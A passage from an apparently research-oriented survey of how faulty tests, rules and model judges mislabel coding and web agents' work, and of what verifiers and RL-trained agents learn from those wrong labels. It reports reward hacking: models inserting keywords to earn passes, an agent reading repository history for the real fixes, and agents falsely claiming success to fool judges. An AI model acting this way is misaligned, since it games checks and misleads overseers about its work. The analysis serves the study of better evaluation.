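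The team found only 34 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original benchmark, whose main defect was tests that check too little. SWE-ABS, by contrast, rejected previously passing patches in nearly two thirds of its sample. Even if many of those rejections were mistaken, the rebuilt benchmark probably still contains a good number of lenient tests.

### Rebuilding WebArena

For web tasks, ServiceNow's rebuild of WebArena addresses both accepting wrong work and rejecting correct work. *WebArena Verified* describes an audit of all 812 tasks that corrected mismatched checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. Agents must now return their answers in a fixed format, with separate fields for the kind of task, whether it succeeded, and any data they found. This replaces checks that searched for a piece of text within the answer.

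The check then compares each piece of data according to its type. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of a task that asks for the number of successful orders in each month. An agent may write "Jan", "January" or "january", because the check converts all three to the same form. It also compares each month's number separately. An answer of 100 should therefore no longer pass when the right number is 10, nor should a dump of the whole database that contains the right value.

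An agent that can't complete a task must now give a reason, such as a missing item or a lack of permission. Previously, a general "N/A" was enough. This should make it harder for an agent to pass an impossible task by giving up without finding out why it is impossible, although it could still guess the reason.

For tasks that change something on a site, *WebArena Verified* checks the data behind the pages. According to ServiceNow's documentation, the check reads a recording of the browser's requests and the responses it received. A redesigned page can't break this check, and researchers can rescore an old attempt without running the site again.

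ServiceNow also gives an example of wrong work that the new check catches. In one task, the agent must retrieve data but only opens the page where the data appears. The original check covered only the final page, so it passed the attempt. The new check also requires the agent to declare that the task was to retrieve data, so the attempt fails.

Each of these requirements could also cause new false negatives. An agent that found the right data but declared the wrong kind of task would fail. *WebArena Verified* can also miss a change that an agent made in an unusual way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent called Baya that can create a requested forum post without sending the browser request that the check tests for. Baya's developers therefore kept the revised instructions but returned to the original WebArena checks for many tasks.

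The rebuild's reported gain is only in false negatives, which fell by about 11% for one baseline agent. Its design and ServiceNow's example make an effect on false positives plausible but don't measure it. Researchers can rescore recorded attempts, so they could measure the effect by having experts label a set of recordings and running the old and new checks on them.

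## What wrong labels do to verifiers trained on them

A check needs tests or a rule that someone wrote for the specific task. An agent fixing a newly reported bug usually has neither, so it can't use a check to choose which of several attempts to submit. Developers instead use *verifiers*, models that read an attempt and predict whether it succeeded. They usually train verifiers on older tasks that do have a check, using its verdicts as labels. The verifier therefore learns from wrong attempts labeled as successes when the check gives false positives, and from correct attempts labeled as failures when it gives false negatives.

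### How a check's verdicts become a verifier

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, set the pattern that most later work follows. Their SWE-Gym has 2,438 tasks, which they built much as SWE-bench's creators built theirs but from 11 other Python repositories. They made and used a verifier in four steps:

1. Run agents on the tasks and run each task's tests on the results. Two of the agents used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a third used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers had trained on the first two agents' successes.
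2. Take 1,318 trajectories that passed and draw 1,318 that failed.
3. Train another copy of the Qwen model to read the task, the trajectory and the patch, and to answer "yes" for the passes and "no" for the failures.
4. On a new task, let the agent make several attempts. Score each one by the probability the verifier gives to "yes", divided by its combined probability for "yes" and "no", and submit the attempt with the highest score.

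On SWE-bench Verified, the Qwen agent passed 20.6% of the tasks with a single attempt. With 16 attempts per task, at least one attempt passed on 42.8% of the tasks, and the attempt the verifier chose passed on 32.0%. Using the verifier's choice gave about half of the possible gain over a single attempt.

Many of the verifier's training labels may have been wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports that 26.1% of the passes in its SWE-Gym audit were wrong. At that rate, about 340 of the 1,318 "yes" examples would be false positives, although the audit examined a different set of patches. Some of the "no" examples were probably correct solutions, since many of the tasks have tests that can reject correct work.

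### Combining a verifier with new tests

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, trained a similar verifier on 5,700 trajectories and paired it with a second model that writes tests for the issue at hand. The combination, which they call a hybrid, chooses among 26 attempts like this:

1. The verifier scores every attempt, and only the highest-scoring ones stay in the running.
2. The repository's existing tests run on these, and the patches that pass the most of them go through.
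3. Each remaining patch gets one point for every newly written test it passes. The verifier's score, which lies between 0 and 1, breaks ties.

| How the attempt was chosen | Tasks passed on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Verifier alone, from 26 attempts | 42.8% |
| Tests alone, from 26 attempts | 43.7% |
| Hybrid, from 26 attempts | 51.0% |
| Any of the 26 attempts passes | 64.4% |

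The tests and the verifier make up for each other's weaknesses. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the new tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best wrong one, so tests alone produced many ties. A few tests, which Jain and colleagues call *toxic*, passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one. These made up as many as 10% of the tests on some tasks. Using the verifier to discard low-scoring patches before using the tests raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%, probably because fewer wrong patches remained that toxic tests could rank too high.

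The new tests help choose an attempt, but they don't correct the labels the verifier learned from. Those labels came from R2E-Gym's own tests, some of them written by a language model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that an automated attacker got a known-wrong patch to pass the tests on at least 25% of R2E-Gym tasks.

### The chance of passing and the chance of being correct

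A verifier trained in this way learns to predict what the check will decide. Let c(x) be the chance that an attempt x is correct, judging by everything the verifier can read in it. As before, a is the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. Adding up correct and wrong passes, as in the formula for precision, gives the chance that x passes and earns a "yes" label:

pass(x) = (1 − b)c(x) + a(1 − c(x)) = a + (1 − a − b)c(x)

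With enough data, the verifier's scores rank attempts by pass(x), the probability that attempt x passes the check, not by c(x), the probability that it is correct. Training on equal numbers of passes and failures shifts the scores but does not change the ranking.

If a and b are the same for all attempts, the second form of the equation is a straight line in c(x) with a slope of 1 − a − b. As long as the two error rates sum to less than 1, the slope is positive, so attempts that are more likely to be correct are also more likely to pass, and their ranking is unchanged. If the slope is zero, the labels carry no information about correctness. If it is negative, the verifier would score attempts higher when they are more likely to be wrong. Gupta and Joshi use the same formula for rewards in training.

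Uniform errors like these mainly increase the amount of data needed. With a and b both at 0.1, a group of attempts that is 80% correct has a pass rate of 74%, and a group that is 40% correct has a pass rate of 42%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 32, and telling the two groups apart with the same confidence takes about 1.7 times as many examples.

A verifier can be more reliable than the labels it learned from. For example, a patch that only deletes a feature might pass one weak test suite and be wrongly labeled correct. If similar patches fail on most other tasks, the verifier learns to give them low scores and would probably reject this one too.

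That protection disappears if the check's errors systematically favour one kind of attempt over another. For example, agents might produce both careful and shallow fixes. Careful fixes handle the general problem, but they often organise the code differently from the reference patch, so overly strict tests reject some of them. Shallow fixes handle little beyond the example in the issue, but they can pass because the test often uses that same example.

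| | Careful fixes | Shallow fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (c) | 80% | 40% |
| Correct work that the check fails (b) | 30% | 0% |
| Wrong work that the check passes (a) | 5% | 40% |
| Correct and passing, (1 − b)c | 56% | 40% |
| Wrong and passing, a(1 − c) | 1% | 24% |
| **All passes** | **57%** | **64%** |

The verifier learns to score shallow fixes above careful ones, although the shallow fixes are correct half as often. More training data would only strengthen this bias. The check is still informative within each group, since a and b sum to 0.35 for careful fixes and 0.4 for shallow ones. The ranking fails only when the verifier compares a careful fix with a shallow one.

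Shallow fixes pass more often than careful ones in this case only because the tests produce both false positives and false negatives. If the tests stopped rejecting correct careful fixes, 81% of careful fixes would pass. If they instead passed only 5% of the wrong shallow fixes, 43% of shallow fixes would pass. Either change would put careful fixes back ahead. When the two kinds are closer in quality, false positives alone can reverse the order. If careful fixes were correct 60% of the time and the tests never rejected correct work, 62% of careful fixes would pass, compared with 64% of shallow fixes.

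Real error rates are unlikely to be uniform. The 25 patches that left a database password unconverted all passed for the same reason, and a test that imports an unguessable function name rejects every solution without that function. But these examples don't show that the errors are large or regular enough to reverse a verifier's ranking.

In *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026), one of the team's models passed the tests 60.0% of the time overall, 72.3% when it had retrieved material such as the original solution, and 51.6% when it had fitted its code to the tests it could see. A verifier trained on these verdicts might learn to treat looking up the answer as a good sign. However, the pass rates don't show how often the verdicts were wrong, and a patch copied from the original solution may well be correct.

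### What trained verifiers respond to

A trajectory contains the agent's patch, its reasoning and its opinion of the result. Jain and colleagues trained one version of their verifier on the patch alone. The attempt it chose passed on 37.6% of the tasks, compared with 42.8% for the version trained on the full trajectory. They also examined the full verifier's attention, the weights a language model gives to different parts of its input, for a wrong SymPy patch it had accepted. The two passages with the most weight were both the agent's claims of success. One was a checklist of what it said it had done, and the other began "Great! The fix works."

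Jain and colleagues conclude that a verifier can treat an agent's confident tone as a sign of success instead of assessing the patch. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because attention weights don't show which passages changed the model's answer and the paper's published example is a single case. A trajectory also records facts, such as the output of tests the agent ran, so a good verifier should do better with it than without it.

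Language models can accept false claims of success without any training on a check's labels. Lù and colleagues tested judges on web tasks using only a prompt, and the judges often accepted whatever the agent claimed. In one task, an agent tried several times to filter a list and failed, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the attempt. In another, the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one from the first row but claimed it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. Gupta and Joshi cite similar results for judging answers to maths problems, where simple text patterns fooled verifiers that write out their reasoning, whether or not they were trained for the job, in up to 77.9% of cases.

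Training on a check's verdicts can make a model less likely to approve failed work. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) started with a Qwen model that approved almost everything and recognised only 51 of 14,704 failed trajectories. After training on test verdicts, the model recognised 9,426 of the failures, or 64%.

Wrong labels could still reinforce a verifier's habit of trusting the agent. An agent that has tried its patch on the example in the issue will sound equally confident whether the patch is correct or only handles that example. If both kinds of patch pass the tests, a confident tone predicts passing better than it predicts correctness, and the verifier learns to give that tone too much weight. Measuring this effect would require trajectories whose correctness someone had checked without relying on the tests.

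### Why the evaluation doesn't reveal the fault

Researchers usually evaluate a verifier the same way they label its training data. Pan and colleagues and Jain and colleagues trained on some repositories and evaluated on others, which guards against memorised answers. But the tests in both sets of repositories come from changes to real projects and have the same typical gaps, so a verifier that has learned to favour patches that exploit those gaps will score higher.

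Suppose that one in ten of an agent's attempts is a shallow fix of the kind described above, and that the verifier always picks a shallow fix if there is one:

| Attempts to choose from | Chosen attempts that pass | Chosen attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 76% |
| 8 | 61% | 57% |
| 16 | 63% | 47% |

The published score would climb steadily as the agent made more attempts, while the share of correct work fell by more than a third. This would happen because choosing the highest score from a larger set gives any overrated kind of attempt more chances to be chosen. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports a version of this problem. Some of its verifiers trained on fewer than about 5,000 examples chose worse as the number of attempts grew, and the paper points out that a single wrong attempt with too high a score is enough to spoil a choice. The problem was detectable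 because those wrong attempts failed the tests; if they had passed, they would have been counted as correct choices.

Shum and colleagues' final verifier raised one agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6% by choosing among 32 attempts. They argue that researchers should also measure *calibration*, meaning whether attempts with a score of 0.64, for example, succeed 64% of the time. This is good advice, but both measures count an attempt as a success if it passes the tests. If 64% of shallow fixes pass the tests but only 40% are correct, a verifier that scores them 0.64 still counts as perfectly calibrated. The verifier's training labels also came from fail-to-pass tests, so a patch that fixed the issue but broke something else could be labeled a success. Most of the wrong patches that Wang and colleagues confirmed were of this kind.

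Hu and Chong's evaluation is circular in the same way, because tests supplied the labels for both training and the final evaluation. The verifier agreed with the tests on 78% of the 43,445 trajectories in the final evaluation. If 10% of the evaluation labels were wrong, a perfect judge of correctness would score only 90%, and the verifier's true accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 88%.

The verifier's 78% is also only 12 points above the 66% that a model would score by always answering "yes". On the trajectories from R2E-Gym, the verifier scored 62%, below the 68% for always answering "yes". Hu and Chong suggest that it had too few examples from that source. Poor labels could also produce this result, and we can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right.

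A different kind of label does not help if the evaluation stays the same. *SWE-Critix* lists Scout, a small verifier from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), as trained on annotations of individual trajectory steps. Choosing among attempts with Scout gives 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. This 2.4-point gain is much smaller than most estimates of how many passes on that benchmark are wrong, so it could come entirely from correct patches or partly from false positives.

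Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* that their labels measure agreement with the benchmark's tests rather than correctness. They trained an agent to write tests for its own patches and rewarded it when those tests caught patches that the official tests reject. The share of accepted patches that passed the official tests rose from 26.8% to 41.7%.

The reward can also penalize the agent for writing a good test. It deducts a quarter of a point when the agent's patch passes the official tests but fails the agent's own test. If the patch is a false positive, the agent loses points for catching a real fault that the official tests missed.

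Labels can also come from what later happens to the code. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) trains a verifier on records of people working with coding agents, using signs such as whether the code survived or the project merged it. It finds that this real-world evidence is necessary, and that survival is a more precise signal than merging. These labels have errors too, since faulty code can survive for months before anyone notices. But the errors don't come from gaps in a benchmark's tests, so scoring the verifier on that benchmark is more likely to reveal them.

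### Trying again until something passes

When a task comes with tests, a developer can let the agent retry until an attempt passes, without using a verifier. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that false positives limit how well this works, however many attempts the agent makes.

Retrying makes an agent more likely to pass the check eventually, but doesn't make that pass more likely to be correct. On a given task, the probability that the first passing attempt is correct equals the check's precision for that agent and task, however many attempts came before it. In the earlier example of an agent that is right 5% of the time, about two in three passes were wrong, and that proportion stays the same with retries. A stronger agent that solves the task half the time on its first attempt is the better choice, even if the weaker one costs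 nothing to run.

The share of passes that are wrong also grows with the number of attempts allowed, because easy tasks pass early and later passes come from hard ones. In a set of 200 tasks, for example, there might be 100 easy ones that the agent always solves on the first attempt. On each of the other 100, an attempt might have a 5% chance of being correct and passing, and a 10% chance of being wrong and passing.

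| Attempts allowed | Tasks that pass | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 105 | 10 |
| 2 | 128 | 109 | 19 |
| 5 | 156 | 119 | 37 |
| 20 | 196 | 132 | 64 |
| No limit | 200 | 133 | 67 |

The score rises to 100%, but only two thirds of the work is correct. Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong pass does. If a wrong pass does four times as much harm as a correct pass does good, a pass has positive expected value only when it is more than 80% likely to be correct. In the example, one attempt is then worth 105 − 40 = 65, two are worth about 35, and five do more harm than good.

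Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern with real models on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. They checked solutions with the original tests, then used the much larger EvalPlus suites to decide whether those that passed were correct. The weaker a model was, the more of its passes were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. To find the best number of attempts, they generated 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem and shuffled their order 1,000 times. When the penalty for a wrong pass was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models compared, and it was zero when the penalty was high enough.

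They observe that these gaps "would have been invisible" if the original tests had also served as the benchmark. Most of the coding verifiers described above are trained and benchmarked on labels from the same kind of test.

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the problems are short functions, so the figure of five attempts should not be applied to today's agents working on whole repositories. For some model families, the share of wrong passes also rose much more slowly, which made more attempts worthwhile. The argument doesn't depend on the models, because an agent that passes most tasks at its first attempt uses its retries on the few that remain, where a pass is the weakest evidence of a correct solution.

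Stroebl and colleagues consider false negatives less serious here, because the agent can keep trying until a correct attempt passes. They acknowledge that a check could reject every correct solution, but doubt that this happens in practice. The pylint task whose tests import the unguessable name `get_annotation` comes close to rejecting every correct solution. If a task had such a strict requirement but otherwise weak tests, retrying would filter out correct solutions and keep wrong ones that met the requirement.

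A verifier could raise the limit if it could tell correct passes from wrong ones. It may be able to, because the study found that wrong passes were less readable and followed naming instructions less often. But a check labels both kinds "yes", so the verifier can learn the difference only indirectly, from similar attempts that failed on other tasks.

### Web trajectories as training data

Developers of web agents often train the next agent to imitate passing trajectories. Lù and colleagues argue that precision matters most for this purpose. A false positive puts a failed attempt into the training data, and the agent learns to repeat the failure. Developers can replace a good example lost to a false negative by running the agent again.

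Based on the overall figures for rules and for the GPT-4o judge, a developer who wants 1,000 correct trajectories would also collect about 190 wrong ones with the benchmarks' rules and about 430 with the judge. The rules miss more of the correct attempts, so the developer would have to run about 50% more attempts than with the judge. For most developers, the cleaner data is probably worth the extra runs. But the rules don't discard correct trajectories at random. If a rule rejects right answers written in full sentences, the new agent will train only on terse ones. Tasks with very strict rules will drop out of the training data.

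*Fara-1.5* (2026) prioritizes precision by keeping a trajectory only if three model-based judges all accept it. The first scores how well the agent carried out the task, the second checks for loops and unnecessary actions, and the third checks that the agent stopped to consult the user when it should have. On live websites, the first judge is the Universal Verifier, a prompted judge that Rosset and colleagues built. They report that it wrongly accepts 1% to 8% of failures, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges.

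This filter can still accept attempts that did not do what the user asked, because *Fara-1.5* uses the Universal Verifier's score for the agent's conduct rather than its separate verdict on the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password can get a full conduct score, even though the user gets nothing. Filtering by conduct makes sense for teaching good habits, but the number of accepted trajectories is not a count of completed tasks.

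Web judges have also been evaluated circularly. Lù and colleagues describe an earlier study that scored judges by their agreement with WebArena's own rules, in which the best judge reached 80.6%. In Lù and colleagues' own WebArena sample, a judge that always matched the experts would have agreed with the rules on only 77% of attempts. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the agents and tasks differed, but such a test could clearly lower a judge's score for correct verdicts.

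The judges in the studies by Lù and colleagues and Rosset and colleagues are general language models given instructions, and both studies use human labels only to evaluate these judges. Neither study trained a web verifier on rule labels and compared it with one trained on human labels. They show how much rules and judges differ from human verdicts, but not how much of a rule's error a verifier would learn from the rule's labels.

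### The comparison that would settle it

The coding studies leave the same question open. Pan, Jain, Shum, and Hu and Chong all took their labels from tests, and none trained a second verifier on corrected labels for the same trajectories. Shum and colleagues came closest when they compared sources of training data. With 32 attempts to choose from, a verifier trained on tasks from SWE-rebench reached a success rate of 61.2%, while one trained on SWE-Gym reached 58.8%. But the two sources differ in tasks and repositories as well as label errors, and success was again measured by the benchmark's tests.

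SWE-Gym would suit a direct experiment, because *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* has already introduced tests to catch its false positives. One verifier would learn from the original labels and another from the corrected ones. A third would learn from the corrected labels with some flipped at random, so that they contained as many false positives and false negatives as the originals. People would then have to judge the attempts each verifier chose, without relying on the tests.

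If the first verifier did worse than the third, the pattern of the errors, and not just their number, would explain the difference. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the pattern matters more than the number when a check's verdicts are used as rewards.

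## What wrong rewards do to coding agents trained on them

Developers also use a check's verdicts directly as rewards, so a pass makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did. Researchers have studied wrong rewards by training the same model on similar or identical tasks and changing mainly the verdicts. These experiments are the best controlled evidence on what models learn from wrong labels, but they cover only agents and other models that write solutions. The same kind of comparison is missing for verifiers, which judge solutions.

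### How a verdict changes the model

Most of these studies use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a close variant. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of it:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task. These form a *group*.
2. The check gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. Each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
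4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass has an advantage of about 1.7, and each failure about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round.

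The effect of a wrong verdict therefore depends on the rest of the group. If one of the two passes is wrong, training reinforces it as much as the correct one. If the only pass is wrong, its advantage is about 2.6 and training pushes the model towards that attempt alone. A task whose tests reject every correct fix usually wastes computing time without misleading the model, because all the attempts fail.

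### Errors that average out

Rad and colleagues analyse a simple case in which every attempt is either right or wrong and the check errs at random. They summarise the check by a number called J, the share of correct attempts it passes minus the share of wrong attempts it passes. This equals 1 − a − b, the slope in the earlier formula for noisy labels. If w is the model's chance of producing a wrong attempt, then during training

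rate of change of w = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong attempts become rarer. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it gets worse. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary when they trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python and flipped some of its rewards at random.

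In this theory, random errors only slow the model's learning. But real training stops after a fixed time, so a model that learns more slowly ends up worse. For the experiments at J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 20.8 with correct rewards, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP and reversed all the test results in randomly chosen groups. The model's average score on other problems stayed within 1 percentage point of normal when they reversed up to 20% of the groups, and within about 2 points at 30%. The losses could be larger, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

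Reversing a whole group is a mild kind of error. It pushes the model the wrong way in that round, but the next round brings a new random draw, and at a rate of 10% about 80% of the learning signal survives on average. Plesner and colleagues also tried finer-grained errors at the same rate:

| What the random errors reversed | Best validation score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| All results in a group | 0.891 |
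| One test's results for a whole group | 0.893 |
| All results of a single attempt | 0.864 |
| Single test results | 0.854 |

One likely reason for the larger losses is that errors in individual verdicts give different rewards to attempts that should get the same one. If all eight attempts in a group are wrong, reversing every verdict passes all eight, so their rewards are still equal and the model learns nothing. If each verdict instead has its own 10% chance of flipping, at least one wrong attempt passes in 57% of such groups, and training reinforces it.

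In all these experiments, Plesner and colleagues drew the errors afresh each time a problem came up. They acknowledge that this doesn't model a check with persistent blind spots.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A weak test suite passes the same wrong program every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of error *systematic* because it depends on what the model wrote. A model can learn to write code that triggers a systematic error, but not a random one.

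Researchers trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added faults to an otherwise perfect check. In one experiment, the check rejected correct answers that used a common notation for formulas. The model stopped using the notation and then learned almost as well as usual. Wrong passes did more damage than wrong rejections. When the check accepted any answer close to the right one, nearly all wrong answers were passing by about the 50th training step. Almost every attempt then received the same reward, and learning stalled.

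In other experiments, the check passed any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy for two of these words:

| Word that always earned a pass | Share of correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| "python" | 0.6% |

The model mostly put "Certainly" in front of its usual working, but when it used "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output instead of doing the sum. The damage thus depended on what else the model did when it used the word. It also depended on how often the untrained model already used the word, because training can reinforce only what the model sometimes produces. The check's initial error rate predicted the damage poorly, since learning could collapse even when very few wrong answers passed at the start.

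In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on repositories whose history still contained the real fixes. At step 10, the agent ran a command to look ahead in the history in about 5% of its attempts, and by step 200 it did so in 99%. This shows how quickly training can spread a trick that earns rewards, although these passes were not false positives.

Weak tests make systematic errors, but the results for keywords may not carry over to them, because a gap in a test suite usually helps with only one task. A patch that wrongly passes one project's tests is no use in another, whereas writing "Certainly" works on every task, as does looking ahead in the repository's history.

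### Weak tests as rewards in a preregistered experiment

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) tested this using faults already present in a real test suite. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same 250 MBPP problems. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem. The other was rewarded for passing the roughly 105 extra tests per problem that the EvalPlus project generated. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds, for 400 steps each, and fixed the main analysis in advance.

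The original tests' reward rate was 8.37 percentage points higher. About 15% of the attempts they rewarded would have failed the extra tests. Some of the extra tests are themselves faulty, so Zhang used written rules to check all 2,821 of these suspect passes. Of these, 47.57% were definitely wrong, or about 7% of all rewarded attempts. In the rest, the extra tests had rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, required an arbitrary convention or timed out. An earlier version of the rules had put the share of suspect passes that were wrong at 69%, but the figure fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests.

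These rewards did the model little measurable harm. On 292 problems that neither copy had trained on, the copy trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher. The upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. Zhang scored both copies with extra tests of the same kind, so the comparison could have revealed an increase in wrong solutions that the original tests miss.

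The share of rewarded attempts that were suspect also barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. It could have grown, because in about 12% of the groups with any pass, every pass was suspect, so training reinforced only suspect attempts. But when Zhang sampled the untrained models and kept the solutions that passed only the original tests, the same wrong outputs appeared at least as often in 9 of 11 recurring cases. Training seems to have preserved mistakes the models already made rather than taught them new ones.

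Two other small models gave similar results, with 45% and 63% of their suspect passes definitely wrong. Their 800-step runs showed no growth either, though the test could easily have missed a moderate rise in one of them. On new problems whose original tests were known to be weak, the first model did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests, but the second did 1.4 points better, so there is no consistent sign of harm.

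Problems likely to produce wrong rewards were easy to identify in advance. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the model before training and noted which problems had solutions that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts on those problems were suspect, compared with 2.1% on the others. Eighteen of the 250 problems accounted for about half of all suspect passes.

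These models wrote single functions, and they were far smaller than today's leading agents. An agent working in a repository has more ways to be wrong without failing a test, so the small gap seen in these models could be larger in other agents.

### Confirming label errors by running code

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (November 2026) is the most complete study of real coding agents. It audits Pan and colleagues' SWE-Gym tasks and releases SWE-Gym-Verified, the set of tasks that passed the audit.

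To confirm that a test rejects correct work, they proceeded as follows:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol separately judged every condition in the fail-to-pass tests. They flagged any that a correct fix might fail because neither the issue nor the repository reveals what the test requires.
2. For each flagged condition, agents running these models wrote a *witness*, a patch that follows the issue but differs from the reference patch in the flagged detail.
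3. The agents ran the tests on the witness. If the flagged condition rejected it, and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue, the task counted as rejecting correct work.
4. In most cases where the models disagreed or were unsure, each reviewed the other's witness and they debated it. This cleared 171 of the 374 tasks that went through it.

Of the 2,001 judged tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects a correct fix. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one upheld the other 128. About half of the verdicts involved behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. Running a witness proves that the test rejects it, but whether the witness is a fair solution is a matter of judgment. Two of the researchers, who didn't know the models' verdicts, both agreed with the models on 33 of 45 flagged conditions.

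Both models looked for wrong patches that had passed the tests, judging each patch without seeing the tests or the reference patch. If both judged a patch wrong, a script had to confirm it by giving the same output before any patch and after the reference patch, but a different output after the agent's patch. Such a difference shows that the agent's patch changed behaviour it should have left alone. In one case, a patch for the data library pandas passed every test but ignored an option called `into`.

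Of 1,854 distinct passing patches, 26.1% were false positives by this rule and another 37.3% were undetermined. The undetermined group includes 172 patches that both models labeled wrong without producing a working script. Counting those as false positives would raise the share to 35%. But when the two researchers looked at 15 of the confirmed false positives, one judged 10 of them wrong and the other judged 12. If those rates held for all the confirmed false positives, the 26.1% would fall to between 17% and 21%.

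*Arctic-SWE* found a different balance of errors from the SWE-Gym audit. Liu and colleagues had an agent write wrong patches for 17,861 tasks from three other training sets and run the tests on those patches. They classed 30.0% of the tasks as too loose and 17.6% as too strict. In one of the loose tasks, the imaging library Pillow crashed when inverting a black-and-white picture. The test calls the function but doesn't check the result, so a patch that returns the picture unchanged earns the full reward. The two audits covered different tasks. Liu and colleagues also gave each task a single verdict, whereas the SWE-Gym audit looked for any condition that could reject a correct fix.

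### Which flawed tasks teach the agent

Tasks often look hard because their tests reject correct fixes. The SWE-Gym team had Qwen3.5-9B, an untrained 9-billion-parameter model, attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had tests that reject correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. These figures exclude tasks that the team could repair by adding the missing requirement to the issue.

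Many developers drop the tasks that a model never solves. This removes many unfair tasks, but most of those have no effect on training. In training on the 512 tasks, the unfair tasks that the model had never solved supplied 11.1% of the groups of attempts, but only 0.9% of the groups whose attempts received different rewards. The unfair tasks that it sometimes solved supplied 19.5% of the groups with different rewards, and this filter keeps all of those tasks.

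One such task was to make pandas warn users that an old way of passing in data would be removed. The issue didn't give the wording of the warning, but the test required the exact text from the real project. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the project's wording, while four others failed only because their wording was different. Training then reinforced those two, although the other four had also done what the issue asked.

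### What the audited tasks gained

The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. Each run had 80 steps, and each step covered 16 tasks with eight attempts at each. The original and audited sets had the same number of never-solved tasks and similar overall difficulty. The scores are averages over the three runs:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro V2 (638 tasks) |
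|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with new tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on the first benchmark and 2.7 points higher on the second than models trained on the original tasks. Results from the two sets of runs overlapped on each benchmark, but averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. Replacing the never-solved tasks did not produce a similar gain overall, even though it gave the model more groups with different rewards.

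This experiment is mainly evidence about false negatives. The audit removed or repaired tasks whose tests reject correct work, but it left the false positives in place, and about a quarter of the passing patches on the audited set were still wrong. The audited set also contained difficult tasks that the model could learn to solve, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of those tasks from the benefit of fairer rewards.

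The result seems to conflict with Egashira and colleagues' finding that systematic false negatives only delay learning. In their experiment, though, the model could avoid the error entirely by dropping one notation. A coding agent can't learn a general rule for guessing the wording of a warning or the name of a hidden function. The coding agent's training was also short, so a delay alone would have lowered the final scores.

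Two other studies report gains from filtering, but neither isolates the effect of removing false positives. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team had an agent judge whether each task's instructions were clear and whether its tests matched them. Some instructions referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests required typos in the output. Training an internal model on the filtered tasks raised its scores on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but not on SWE-bench Verified. The filter removed tasks with unclear instructions, tests that passed wrong solutions, and tests that failed correct ones, so any of these changes could explain the gain.

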